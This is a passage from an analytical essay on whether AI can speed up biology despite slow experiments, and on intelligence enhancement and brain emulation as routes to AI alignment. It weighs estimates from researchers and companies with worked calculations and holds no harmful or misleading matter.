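Amodei nevertheless expects very capable AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He argues that new tools and techniques, such as gene editing and better microscopes, drive more than half of the field's progress, and that researchers make only about one such major discovery a year. The same few people often make several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AIs could work on them at the same time.

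He adds that some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Better thinking about the data they already had could probably have saved some of those years, but not all of them. Biologists worked out in 2005 that CRISPR was an immune system by matching its DNA to that of viruses, and databases of viral DNA had been far smaller in the 1980s. They then needed more experiments to make it edit genes.

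Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would be a hundredfold speed-up, but a single year leaves too little time for experiments that have to be done one after another, however many AIs are working. He thinks experiments impose a fixed delay rather than a cap on how much people can eventually discover, and that AI will gradually find ways around some of the delay.

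Others think he is too cautious. A commenter replying to the essay under the forum post *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way around most of these bottlenecks. The objection to a firm cap is fair, but it gives no reason to expect any particular value of k.

### Can thought replace experiments?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect slow experiments to limit AI much less than most people suppose. They think a sufficiently intelligent AI would often notice that old observations contain the answer. It might also find a quicker test, run many unreliable tests at once and combine their results, or put several tests into one experiment and separate the results afterwards. Sometimes it could skip the test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. It could also invent faster equipment, such as bacteria that respond to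 radio signals and carry out instructions sooner than a human technician could.

Their historical examples support some of these methods better than others. By 1915, astronomers had known for over fifty years that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's general relativity gave the right figure that year. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers could tell Einstein was right before astronomers confirmed, during the 1919 eclipse, that the Sun bends starlight. Here thought could replace an experiment because astronomers had already spent centuries collecting the data.

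Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* makes the bolder claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, the blogger titotal objects that Newton's theory explains the apple just as well and is far simpler to write down. Yudkowsky had allowed that Newton's theory might look more likely at that stage. But the superintelligence would then need more data to choose between the two, like the particle physicists in Amodei's example.

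Scientists on the Human Genome Project still had to read the DNA, but they found ways to do it faster. They mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment, and finished $300 million under a budget of $3 billion. The project took 13 years instead of the planned 15, a speed-up of only about 15%. Later progress was much greater. According to Niko McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, the price of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. But this took twenty years, and sequencing, unlike some experiments, doesn't require waiting for an animal to grow up.

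Space probes are better evidence that people can manage with fewer experiments. Software engineers test constantly because tests are cheap, whereas probe designers do most of their thinking before launch and pack in as many instruments as they can. They can do this because they know the laws of motion and can simulate the flight. Biologists usually can't predict in this way whether a bacterium will make a working protein from a particular plant gene, and McCarty says nobody really knows until they try it.

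Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that engineers prepared the first GPS satellites to keep time both with and without Einstein's corrections, so they didn't have to settle before launch whether the corrections were needed. Preparing for two possibilities takes little extra work, but a drug company with a thousand possible target proteins can't make a drug for each.

### Is data scarcer than thought?

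In an essay replying to Amodei, McCarty says he thinks that most of what slows biology down is physical. Copying a gene and putting it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week. He doubts that biologists could make full use of a superintelligence today, because they have too little good data to train it on. Duraisamy makes a similar point about AlphaFold, estimating that its training data took the equivalent of 100,000 PhD-years to produce.

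Amodei agrees that biology lacks good data, so he and McCarty disagree mainly about what has to come first. McCarty wants scientists to develop faster experiments and better measuring tools so that they can train better AI, while Amodei expects AI to invent those tools.

One of McCarty's examples suggests why inventing them may require more than thinking. Samuel Rodriques, the proponent of focused research organisations, spent six months finding out why a project in his laboratory kept failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. An AI with only the project's data would have had no record of the chemical, so a person, or a robot with good enough sensors, would still have had to examine the equipment.

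The same disagreement extends to drug testing. Amodei has since guessed that clinical trials of AI-designed drugs might take only a year. Ruxandra Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main obstacle.

### A model in which thought partly replaces experiments

Economists have a formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* The debate there is about whether AIs that improve AI would soon run short of computer chips for their experiments. The same formula can describe a laboratory:

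Y = (a × T^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, T the amount of thinking and E the capacity for experiments, all equal to 1 today. The weight a is the relative importance of thinking, and ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other.

If ρ is negative, progress has a ceiling. As T grows without limit, T^ρ shrinks to zero, which leaves Y = (1 − a)^(1/ρ) × E. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, that is 0.5^(−5), so unlimited thinking makes progress at most 32 times as fast. At ρ = −1 the formula turns into Amdahl's law with f = 0.5, and the ceiling is 2. At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling. With equal weights and experiments held fixed, the results are:

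| ρ | Speed-up with 1,000 times as much thinking | Speed-up with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | No limit |

Moving ρ from −0.2 to −0.1 raises the ceiling on the speed-up from 32 to 1,024, but the speed-up from a thousand times as much thinking less than doubles. A high ceiling can therefore matter little in practice. The speed-up also depends on the weight given to thinking. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), set ρ at 0 and give thinking a weight of 0.7, because labour makes up about 70% of US spending on research and development. A thousandfold increase in thinking would then multiply research effort by about 126. With the same weight and ρ at −0.2, the ceiling would be about 410 instead of 32.

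Estimates of ρ vary widely. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) compares US patent applications from 1968 to 2019 with the number of researchers and the stock of research equipment and other research capital. Its results correspond to a ρ between about −0.43 and −0.25, or a ceiling between 5 and 16 with equal weights. But capital per researcher only roughly doubled over that period, so the data are a weak basis for predicting the effect of a thousandfold change. Patents are also a crude measure of discovery.

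For AI research, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, reached opposite conclusions using data from the same four companies. When they treated researchers and computing power as the two inputs, each could replace the other so easily that there was no ceiling. When they replaced computing power with the number of experiments on models close in size to the largest, extra thinking was useless without extra experiments. They had only 27 data points and estimated many of the figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still leaves the role of computing power in experiments to future research.

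In a comment under Davidson's post, Ryan Greenblatt objects that computing power for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while the number of researchers has grown far less. If neither could replace the other, the shortage of researchers should have become crippling by now. Davidson found this persuasive for the simplest version of the model, and thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

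None of these estimates is for laboratory science, where ρ could well be lower. When AI researchers find a more efficient algorithm, they can run more experiments on the same chips, but a better algorithm doesn't make human cells divide faster. But Davidson notes that estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because people reorganise their work around whatever has become plentiful. Amodei expects the same of biology. Nobody knows how long that reorganisation would take in laboratories.

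### What working in parallel can't speed up

A company that can run one AI researcher can usually run thousands of copies. Trammell (2026) explains why the extra copies may help less than expected in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI. Doubling the number of workers can double the number of cars they build, but a second research team adds nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

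Trammell imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test an improvement, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. He calls such aids "parallelization technology" and argues that progress depends on whether it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers. He says this question has "barely been studied" and suggests measuring the effect by giving the same problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents.

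More researchers can still work on more problems at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes this distinction for AI agents. In its model, they can do more routine work in the same time but can't shorten the part of a task that needs new human judgement. Society would benefit a great deal from a thousand medical projects running in parallel. Parallel work would help less with the plan to enhance human intelligence or emulate a brain before superintelligence arrives, because that plan depends on finishing one particular project in time.

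Parallel work removes delays that come from queues. If a laboratory has 1,000 compounds to test and one machine, it can buy more machines. Parallel work can sometimes remove delays between rounds of experiments too, but this requires many more experiments. Suppose a treatment involves five choices with ten options each. A laboratory that can settle them one at a time needs five rounds of ten experiments, or 50 in total. To finish in a single round, it would have to test all 100,000 combinations. Recursion's robots could run that many tests on cells in a day. If each round lasted the two or three years that a mouse lives, doing one round instead of five would save about a decade, but few laboratories could look after 100,000 groups of mice.

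The length of a round is harder to change. Human cells divide about once a day, no matter how many dishes a laboratory has. Biologists can sometimes switch to a faster-growing organism. McCarty suggests replacing the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh bacterium that divides in less than 10. This helps when biologists use the bacteria only to copy DNA, but not when they are studying human cells.

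Human development is the extreme case, because researchers need about two decades to observe directly how a change to an embryo affects the way an adult thinks. They could instead look for an early sign that predicts the adult outcome. Amodei wants signs like this for ageing research, ones that remain reliable when people optimise for them. But someone has to wait for the outcome at least once to find out how well an early sign predicts it. Records of people who are already adults can help if the new treatment works through the same causes as the natural differences between those people.

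### Can a narrow AI invent new experiments?

The people who expect AI to get around slow experiments are mostly talking about general AI. Amodei's forecast assumes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, a definition he repeated in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wants it to do everything a biologist does, including inventing new methods, and calls AlphaFold "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that could build radio-controlled bacteria, and it would need to know a lot of engineering as well as biology.

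This is a problem for anyone who hopes a narrow AI would be safer. A narrow AI can reduce the number of experiments needed within a method people have already set up, as the software in the review by Adesiji and colleagues did. It can also make some new measurements unnecessary by learning from an archive, as AlphaFold does. Neither ability would be enough to invent the next gene-editing tool or microscope.

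Automated protein evolution has the same limitation. In a technique called PRANCE, robots help evolve proteins much faster than nature does. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* explains that directed evolution, the approach behind PRANCE, needs a defined set of possible changes and a measurable sign of progress, so it doesn't help when scientists don't yet know what to measure.

MIRI's sketch of a safer medical AI depends on leaving programming and much else out of the AI's training. But inventing experiments often requires combining distant subjects. Developing a way to switch neurons on with light, for instance, took optics and genetics as well as neuroscience. Automating an experiment also usually requires programming. Each added subject would make the AI better at inventing experiments but move it further from the system MIRI described.

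People could invent new methods themselves and use narrow AI for the rest. This would preserve the safety advantage, but new methods would arrive only as fast as people could think of them. Amodei suggests that general AI could design better specialised tools, but developers would have to build the general AI first.

Testing can partly answer how general an AI must be to do this work. ARIA (2026), a British government research funder, has begun exploring a test in which AI models try to discover hidden rules by designing experiments with made-up instruments. If a model with little knowledge outside one science did well, building specialized AI would look more promising. But the test supplies the instruments, so it would not show whether such a model could invent new ones.

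## Could AI speed up human intelligence enhancement?

AI could speed up some of the laboratory work behind human intelligence enhancement, but two obstacles would remain. Geneticists have too few genomes paired with good cognitive tests, which limits how well they can predict ability from DNA. A person also takes about twenty years to grow up, so nobody can quickly check the full effect of a method that starts with an embryo.

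| Route | What it involves | Quickest useful check | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Choosing among a couple's IVF embryos by predicted ability | Compare adult siblings | Follow the children |
| Eggs and sperm from stem cells | Making many more embryos to choose from | Compare the cells with natural eggs and sperm | Breed animals, then follow the children |
| Gene editing | Changing DNA in embryos or adult brains | Read the edited DNA | Follow the children or the treated adults |
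| Brain–computer interfaces | Connecting electrodes to neurons | Test an adult before and after | Follow the same adult for years |

### How geneticists predict ability from DNA

Some genetic tests are very reliable. Sickle cell disease, for example, comes from a specific mutation in one gene (Porneso, 2026, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*). But cognitive ability depends on thousands of DNA differences between people, called variants, most of which have a tiny effect.

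To train a predictor, geneticists collect DNA and cognitive test scores from hundreds of thousands of people. For each variant, they estimate how much the average test score changes with each extra copy. They then add up the effects of everything a person inherited:

polygenic score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Here x₁ is the number of copies of the first variant the person has (0, 1 or 2), w₁ is that variant's estimated effect, and so on for up to several million variants.

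A polygenic score can predict well for the wrong reason. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how some early studies picked up variants that were just more common in well-off groups. Such a variant helps predict which unrelated people will do well, but it doesn't help choose between two embryos with the same parents.

Geneticists therefore test polygenic scores on siblings. Siblings have the same parents and usually the same home, but each inherits a random selection of their parents' variants. If the sibling with the higher score also tends to do better on cognitive tests, the DNA itself is probably responsible. Choosing between embryos is a very similar comparison, and researchers can test the scores on adult siblings now, without waiting for embryos to grow up.

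Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, ran this test on non-identical twins from England and Wales. The polygenic score's correlation with general cognitive ability was 0.30 among unrelated young adults but only 0.15 between twins. For height, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.53, so not every genetic prediction weakens this much between siblings. Lin (2026), in *What do polygenic scores really predict*, argues that the correlation among unrelated people is still useful for predicting how people in general will do, but that embryo selection depends on the correlation between siblings.

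Companies report better results. In September 2026 the American start-up Nucleus Genomics presented a predictor that uses about seven million variants. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, it explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability within families in data from about 40,000 siblings. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 (the square root of 0.19), nearly three times the figure from the twins.

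Better training data and methods probably explain part of the gap, since Lin and colleagues based their score on a 2018 genome study. Correcting for unreliable tests may also explain part of it. A widely used test in UK Biobank, a large British health database, has only 13 questions, and the same person can score quite differently on another day. One company's predictor had a correlation of 0.36 with scores on this test between siblings. The test's reliability, the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences between people, is about 0.61. Dividing 0.36 by the square root of 0.61 gives a correlation of 0.46 with the underlying ability. This correction is standard, and parents presumably care more about ability than a score on a five-minute test. But the company keeps details of its method secret, so other scientists can't rebuild the predictor.

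Even with a correlation of 0.44, the sibling with the higher polygenic score has the higher IQ only about 64% of the time, if the bell-curve assumptions hold. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, which reviews American advertisements, found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest future IQ. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the company will appeal.

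### How many IQ points can selection add?

The best-of-N formula gives the expected gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score:

gain = r × σ × E[max of N]

Choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ gives an expected gain of r × σ × E[max of N] over the couple's average embryo. Here r is the correlation between predicted and actual IQ among siblings, σ is the standard deviation of IQ within a family, and E[max of N] is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten embryos. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the whole population, and siblings' IQs have a correlation of about 0.5, so σ is 15 × √(1 − 0.5), or about 10.6 points. If r is 0.3, the expected gain is 0.3 × 10.6 × 1.54, or about 5 points.

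| Correlation between siblings | Best of 10 embryos | Best of 1,000 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (Lin and colleagues) | 2.4 points | 5.2 points |
| 0.30 | 4.9 points | 10 points |
| 0.44 (Nucleus) | 7.2 points | 15 points |
| 0.71 (perfect genetic predictor) | 12 points | 24 points |

Using 0.44 instead of 0.3 gives a gain that matches Nucleus's estimate of 7.2 points. Nucleus also gives a figure of 14.3 points, but Radar Digital points out that this is the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos.

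These gains depend on all ten embryos being healthy and equally likely to lead to a birth, on the parents choosing only by predicted IQ, and on results from adult siblings holding for children born decades later. Many couples have fewer than ten embryos. With five, Nucleus's predictor would add about 5 points.

The table's last row assumes that genes account for half of the variation in cognitive ability, roughly as twin studies find. On that assumption, perfect DNA analysis would add only 4 or 5 points to the gain Nucleus says it can already achieve with ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* also considers selection of limited use for traits such as IQ, though it finds larger benefits for avoiding some diseases. Gains of this size are close to the five points from a treatment that Arbital considered too weak to bring alignment any nearer.

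### Would better analysis or more data help most?

*Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* compared genome studies of four sizes, from 146,467 to 490,700 people. Every increase in size improved the resulting predictor, both in the general population and within families.

Better analysis has also helped. To reach the larger sample sizes, the researchers estimated missing test scores from other data about the participants. Companies have used similar methods to get more from UK Biobank's data. But an estimated test score can't contain information that nobody collected, and no method can accurately measure millions of tiny effects in too few people.

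A more elaborate model may also predict little better than one that simply adds up the effects of genetic variants. Lin and colleagues saw no sign that the relationship between polygenic scores and ability changes at high or low scores, so addition seems to work well within the normal range. An AI far better than any human geneticist would still be adding up effects it couldn't estimate precisely.

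Better tests would make each genome more useful. With a test whose reliability is 0.61, geneticists need about 1.6 times as many people as they would with a perfect test. If reading a person's DNA and giving them an hour-long test cost, say, $200, data on a million people would cost $200 million. Some armies and school systems have already tested large numbers of people, so adding DNA to their records might cost less. These people have already grown up, so the main obstacles are money and permission.

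Following selected children would take longer. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, found that scores based on adult ability predict almost nothing in infancy but 12% of the variation by early adulthood. Testing babies therefore can't show whether selection has worked. Testing children aged seven to ten would give some evidence, because the correlation between twins was already 0.12 at that age. Finding out whether the children become unusually good researchers would take twenty years or more.

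IQ is also only a rough measure of the ability to solve alignment. Suppose a polygenic score correlates at 0.44 with IQ, and IQ correlates at 0.5 with skill at alignment research. The 0.5 is an illustration, since nobody has measured it. If the score is related to that skill only through IQ, its correlation with the skill is 0.22.

### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

Doctors can collect only a limited number of eggs from a woman. Biologists hope to avoid this limit by turning skin or blood cells into stem cells, and those into eggs or sperm. In 2016 a Japanese team did this with mice and produced healthy pups, though fewer than one in twenty embryos survived to birth. Nobody has yet made reliable human eggs this way.

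Choosing from more embryos would help, but with diminishing returns. With Nucleus's predictor, choosing the best of a thousand embryos would add about 15 points, and the best of a million about 23. So advocates want to repeat the selection. Biologists would pick the best cells, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine them, and pick again, without raising a child between rounds.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) thinks such methods could raise a polygenic score by ten standard deviations. A score that explains 12% of the variation in IQ has a correlation of about 0.35 with it. He rounds this down to a third, which gives an IQ gain of about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. That is less than half of his goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above average. If the correlation between twins is the right one to use, the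 gain would be only about 22 points.

Researchers cannot confirm either figure by testing living adults. Among ten billion people, the highest polygenic score would be about 6.5 standard deviations above average, so nobody scores as high as ten. The predictor might still work at that level, since breeders have changed farm animals far beyond the range of their ancestors. But breeders check the animals every generation, and repeated selection in a dish would skip those checks. Even with them, some of the most extreme farm animals, such as very fast-growing chickens, have serious health problems.

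Benson-Tilsen thinks the main technical obstacle is the cells' epigenetic state, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry different marks, and an embryo with the wrong ones may not develop properly. Biologists don't fully know which marks are needed or how to produce them.

AI might help more with growing eggs and sperm in the lab than with genetic prediction. Biologists can measure how closely lab-grown cells match natural eggs and sperm, which provides the kind of graded score that suits AI. There is no accurate simulator of a developing egg, but a laboratory can test many recipes for growing the cells at once.

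Each attempt takes weeks or months because cells need time to develop. A laboratory that needed 30 rounds of three months each would take seven and a half years. If AI chose experiments well enough to reduce this to five rounds, the work would take 15 months. That sixfold saving is probably optimistic, because it matches the median for self-driving laboratories, which were mostly compared with random choices of experiments.

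Matching every measured mark would not guarantee a healthy child, since the cells could differ in ways nobody measured. Biologists would have to breed animals, probably including monkeys, and follow them for years before trying the method in people.

### Gene editing

With editing, biologists could add helpful variants that neither parent has, but they would need more precise knowledge than selection requires. Neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a variant that has no effect on ability can still predict it because it sits near one that does. An embryo selected for the variant with no effect will probably have the important one too, but editing in the former alone would do nothing. Genome language models may help biologists tell the two apart, because they can estimate the effect of changing a single letter of DNA.

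Current work on embryos focuses on disease. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that scientists have edited human embryos at the one-cell stage. Origin Genomics, a New York start-up, is testing its own method for repairing disease-causing genes. According to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026), the company aims to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

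Raising intelligence would take many more edits. If each added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 50 points would require 250 edits. If each edit succeeded 99% of the time, the chance that all 250 would succeed is about 8%. Biologists could improve the odds by editing stem cells, sequencing their DNA and discarding the failures.

DNA sequencing can confirm within days that genetic edits are in place, but neither sequencing nor any existing simulator can show what hundreds of edits do together in a developing brain.

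Amdahl's law limits how much AI could speed up either editing or stem-cell reproduction. Suppose the laboratory work would take 30 years and the first children would then need 20 years to grow up. If AI made the laboratory work ten times faster, the total would fall from 50 years to 23, and speeding up that work further could not bring the total below 20.

Editing the brains of adults would avoid the wait, and the patients could consent. But the editing tools would have to reach a huge number of brain cells without damaging their DNA, and many of the relevant genes have their effect during childhood. Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that this approach could raise intelligence by at most two or three standard deviations.

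### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface uses electrodes to read signals from neurons and sometimes to send signals back. It can help a paralysed person move a cursor, but making a healthy person better at research is a different problem. Benson-Tilsen argues that nobody knows what a computer should do with a brain's signals to improve the person's thinking. He sees more promise in connecting distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, and letting the neurons learn to use the new links.

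According to a 2024 estimate, implants offered fewer than 10,000 connections, and a large effect within one brain would probably need more than a million. Electrodes also killed more neurons than they recorded from, so adding more could do more harm than good. Connecting two people might need about a hundredth as many connections, but it is less clear that this would make either person better at solving hard problems.

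Researchers can check the effects of a brain implant faster than those of any change to an embryo. They can test an adult before and after surgery, then switch the implant off and repeat the test. AI could learn to interpret a patient's signals from the recordings, and could adjust the implant several times a day. AI would help less with the damage implants do to neurons, because engineers have to try each new electrode in living tissue and wait to see whether scarring develops. No simulator of a whole human brain exists, so engineers also can't predict whether an extra million connections would improve someone's thinking.

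### Would enhanced people be aligned?

MIRI argues for enhancement partly on the grounds that people come "pre-aligned", because they share basic motives. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, its collection of resources for biologists, funders and policymakers, adds that people have some chance of recognising who is truly kind.

Sceptics reply that people are a bad example of solved alignment. Some lie, plot and abuse power, and being clever makes them better at it. Developers can copy an AI, record its internal activity, return it to an earlier state and retrain it, but they can't do any of this with a person. If people can't align a machine even with these advantages, the sceptics see little hope of aligning enhanced humans. They add that human values come largely from culture and language, so AI can learn them too.

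Selecting for kindness as well as intelligence would be difficult. Lin and colleagues say that, among behavioural traits, polygenic scores work best for cognitive and educational ones. Kindness is also harder to test than reasoning, because people can pretend to be kind.

Being able to inspect and retrain an AI helps only if developers can recognise and remove bad motives, and MIRI doubts that they can. People also have long experience of living with very clever humans, which is some reason to trust those whose abilities stay within the natural range. That experience is much weaker evidence about someone seven standard deviations above average, and nobody could have reliably predicted that person's abilities either.

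According to MIRI's collection, enhanced people might still design better treaties and institutions even if they failed to solve alignment. They could also speed up medicine and other sciences, which would weaken the case for rushing to build superhuman AI. But they could speed up AI research as well, as Benson-Tilsen has acknowledged elsewhere.

### Safety, consent and fairness

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that there is too little evidence to offer polygenic screening of embryos as a clinical service. One worry is that choosing for one trait could worsen another. The embryo-selection company Herasight says it has found this to be rare, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. Choosing an embryo with a low risk of schizophrenia, for example, also tends to lower the risk of severe depression.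 This offers some reassurance about choosing among ten embryos, but little evidence about genomes outside the natural range.

A child can't consent to selection or editing. Benson-Tilsen accepts this as a drawback and answers that parents could also choose genes for exceptional health and sanity. That answer depends on predictors for those traits, and nobody can check those predictors at the extremes either. It also doesn't address whether parents should create a child partly to solve a problem for everyone else.

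D'Agostino (2026) points out in *Optimized Offspring* that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Public funding could lower the price, but it wouldn't make the predictors equally accurate for everyone, because geneticists have trained them mostly on people of European ancestry. In a group of American children, one company's score had only about 66% of its usual effect in African Americans and 59% in East Asian Americans. Correcting this would require more genomes and good cognitive tests from people whom existing databases leave out.

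## Could AI speed up brain emulation and the study of the brain?

AI has already made it far cheaper to trace neurons through microscope images, which is one stage of brain emulation. But scanning a whole mouse brain would still take years, and biologists can record the activity of only about 1% of its neurons at once. They also have no test for whether a copy of a human brain thinks like the original.

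### What an emulation has to copy

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out the first detailed roadmap for the field. It distinguished an emulation, which has to produce a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it couldn't.

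An emulation needs three kinds of data:

- **Wiring:** which neurons connect to which. The connections are called synapses, and a complete map of them is a connectome.
- **Activity:** which neurons fire, and when, in a living animal.
- **Properties of cells and synapses:** for example, whether a synapse excites or quiets the next neuron, how strongly, and how experience changes it.

Biologists can take their time mapping the wiring of a dead brain, but they have to record activity while the animal is alive. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They therefore propose learning from small animals how a brain's structure determines its activity, then using that knowledge to infer the activity that can't be recorded in larger brains.

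AlphaFold solved a similar problem, but it had well over 100,000 measured protein structures to learn from. Very few animals have had both their activity recorded and their wiring mapped. A single brain contains thousands of neurons to learn from, though they all come from one individual.

### Mapping the wiring

Biologists map a connectome by preserving a brain chemically, cutting it into very thin layers and photographing each layer with an electron microscope. Each neuron appears as a small patch in thousands of images, and somebody has to work out which patches belong to the same neuron. The first connectome, of a roundworm with about 300 neurons, took 15 years because biologists traced the neurons on printed images with coloured pens.

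Programs now do most of the tracing of neurons in brain images. They learn from images that people have labelled, and people then proofread the results for places where the program has joined two neurons or split one. This work suits AI because a person can check a doubtful connection by looking at the images again.

| Wiring map | Neurons | Synapses | Work involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, 1986 | About 300 | About 5,000 | 15 years, traced by hand |
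| Female fruit fly brain, 2024 | 139,255 | About 50 million | 21 million images |
| Male fruit fly brain and nerve cord, 2026 | 166,700 | 124 million | Seven microscopes for a year |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, 2025 | About 120,000 | 523 million | People have proofread only a small fraction |

The 2024 map was the first of a whole adult fly brain, and anyone can use it, as Rivera (2024) notes in *Researchers Create First Adult Fruit Fly Brain Connectome*. The 2026 map adds the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, so biologists can follow signals from the eyes to the legs. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* gives the map's size and scanning time, and Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as fully proofread. Nobody has mapped a mammal's brain nearly as completely. The mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is about 0.2% of the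 mouse's brain. In a similar piece of human cortex, people have fully proofread only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

Proofreading was until recently by far the largest cost of mapping a brain. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion. Proofreading would therefore account for at least 95% of the total. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI methods make at least ten times fewer of the most important errors. They think this lowers the cost of proofreading a cubic millimetre of mammal brain to about the cost of imaging it.

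Biologists are developing a second check. They can make each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which works as a barcode. If two fragments carry the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron, even if the images between them are unclear.

### How long would a whole mouse brain take?

Imaging the male fly's 166,700 neurons took seven microscope-years, or about 22 minutes per neuron. At the same rate, a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, would take about 2,900 microscope-years, or almost 150 years with 20 microscopes.

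The Wellcome Trust estimated that scanning a mouse brain would take five years with 20 microscopes. That is 100 microscope-years, or about 45 seconds per neuron, which is about 30 times as fast per neuron as the fly team's scanning. Microscopes that scan with many beams at once could provide much of that speed. But comparing speeds per neuron probably understates the difficulty, because mouse neurons are larger and spread through more tissue.

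The cost depends mainly on whether the improvement in proofreading holds for a whole brain:

| Assumption about proofreading | Total cost of a mouse connectome | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust estimate, 2023 | $7–21 billion | About $100–300 |
| Same cost as imaging | $400–600 million | About $6–9 |

For comparison, recent maps of young zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron, and the original worm map about $16,500.

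Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a mouse brain would fill about one exabyte (a million terabytes), and images of a human brain at least 2,000 times as much. Even at the Wellcome Trust's faster rate, imaging a human brain would take one microscope 200,000 years, or 10,000 microscopes 20 years. Imaging alone would cost at least $400 billion.

AI can make the images easier to interpret, but biologists still have to take them. Expansion microscopy may speed this up. Biologists swell the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses. The method also preserves labels that identify particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly miss. Biologists have used light microscopes to image whole mouse brains orders of magnitude faster than electron microscopes could, but not yet in enough detail to trace every connection. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million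 effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million fly images, wants to make his existing fast imaging method available across biology.

### Recording a living brain

Biologists usually record large numbers of neurons with calcium imaging. They give an animal a gene for a protein that glows when a neuron is active, then film the brain. This method has captured about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, about half of a worm's neurons, and up to a million neurons in a mouse. But the cameras usually take only 1 to 30 images a second, too slow to show each time a neuron fires. Electrodes are fast enough, but they reach at most a few thousand neurons.

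A wiring diagram can't yet make up for the missing recordings. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate worm neurons one at a time and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't travel as the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they don't touch. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, but the best worm models still reproduce only simple behaviour such as crawling.

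The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* names experimental data as the main bottleneck, not hardware or algorithms. It suggests that faithful models of brains with under a million neurons are increasingly plausible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern AI chip can already calculate fast enough to run a simple model of a mouse brain, but lacks the 1–2 terabytes of memory the model would need. The Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, thinks a human emulation is probably a few decades away. Like enhancement, emulation would probably come too late to help with alignment unless AI development slowed down a great deal.

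### Can AI predict what a brain will do next?

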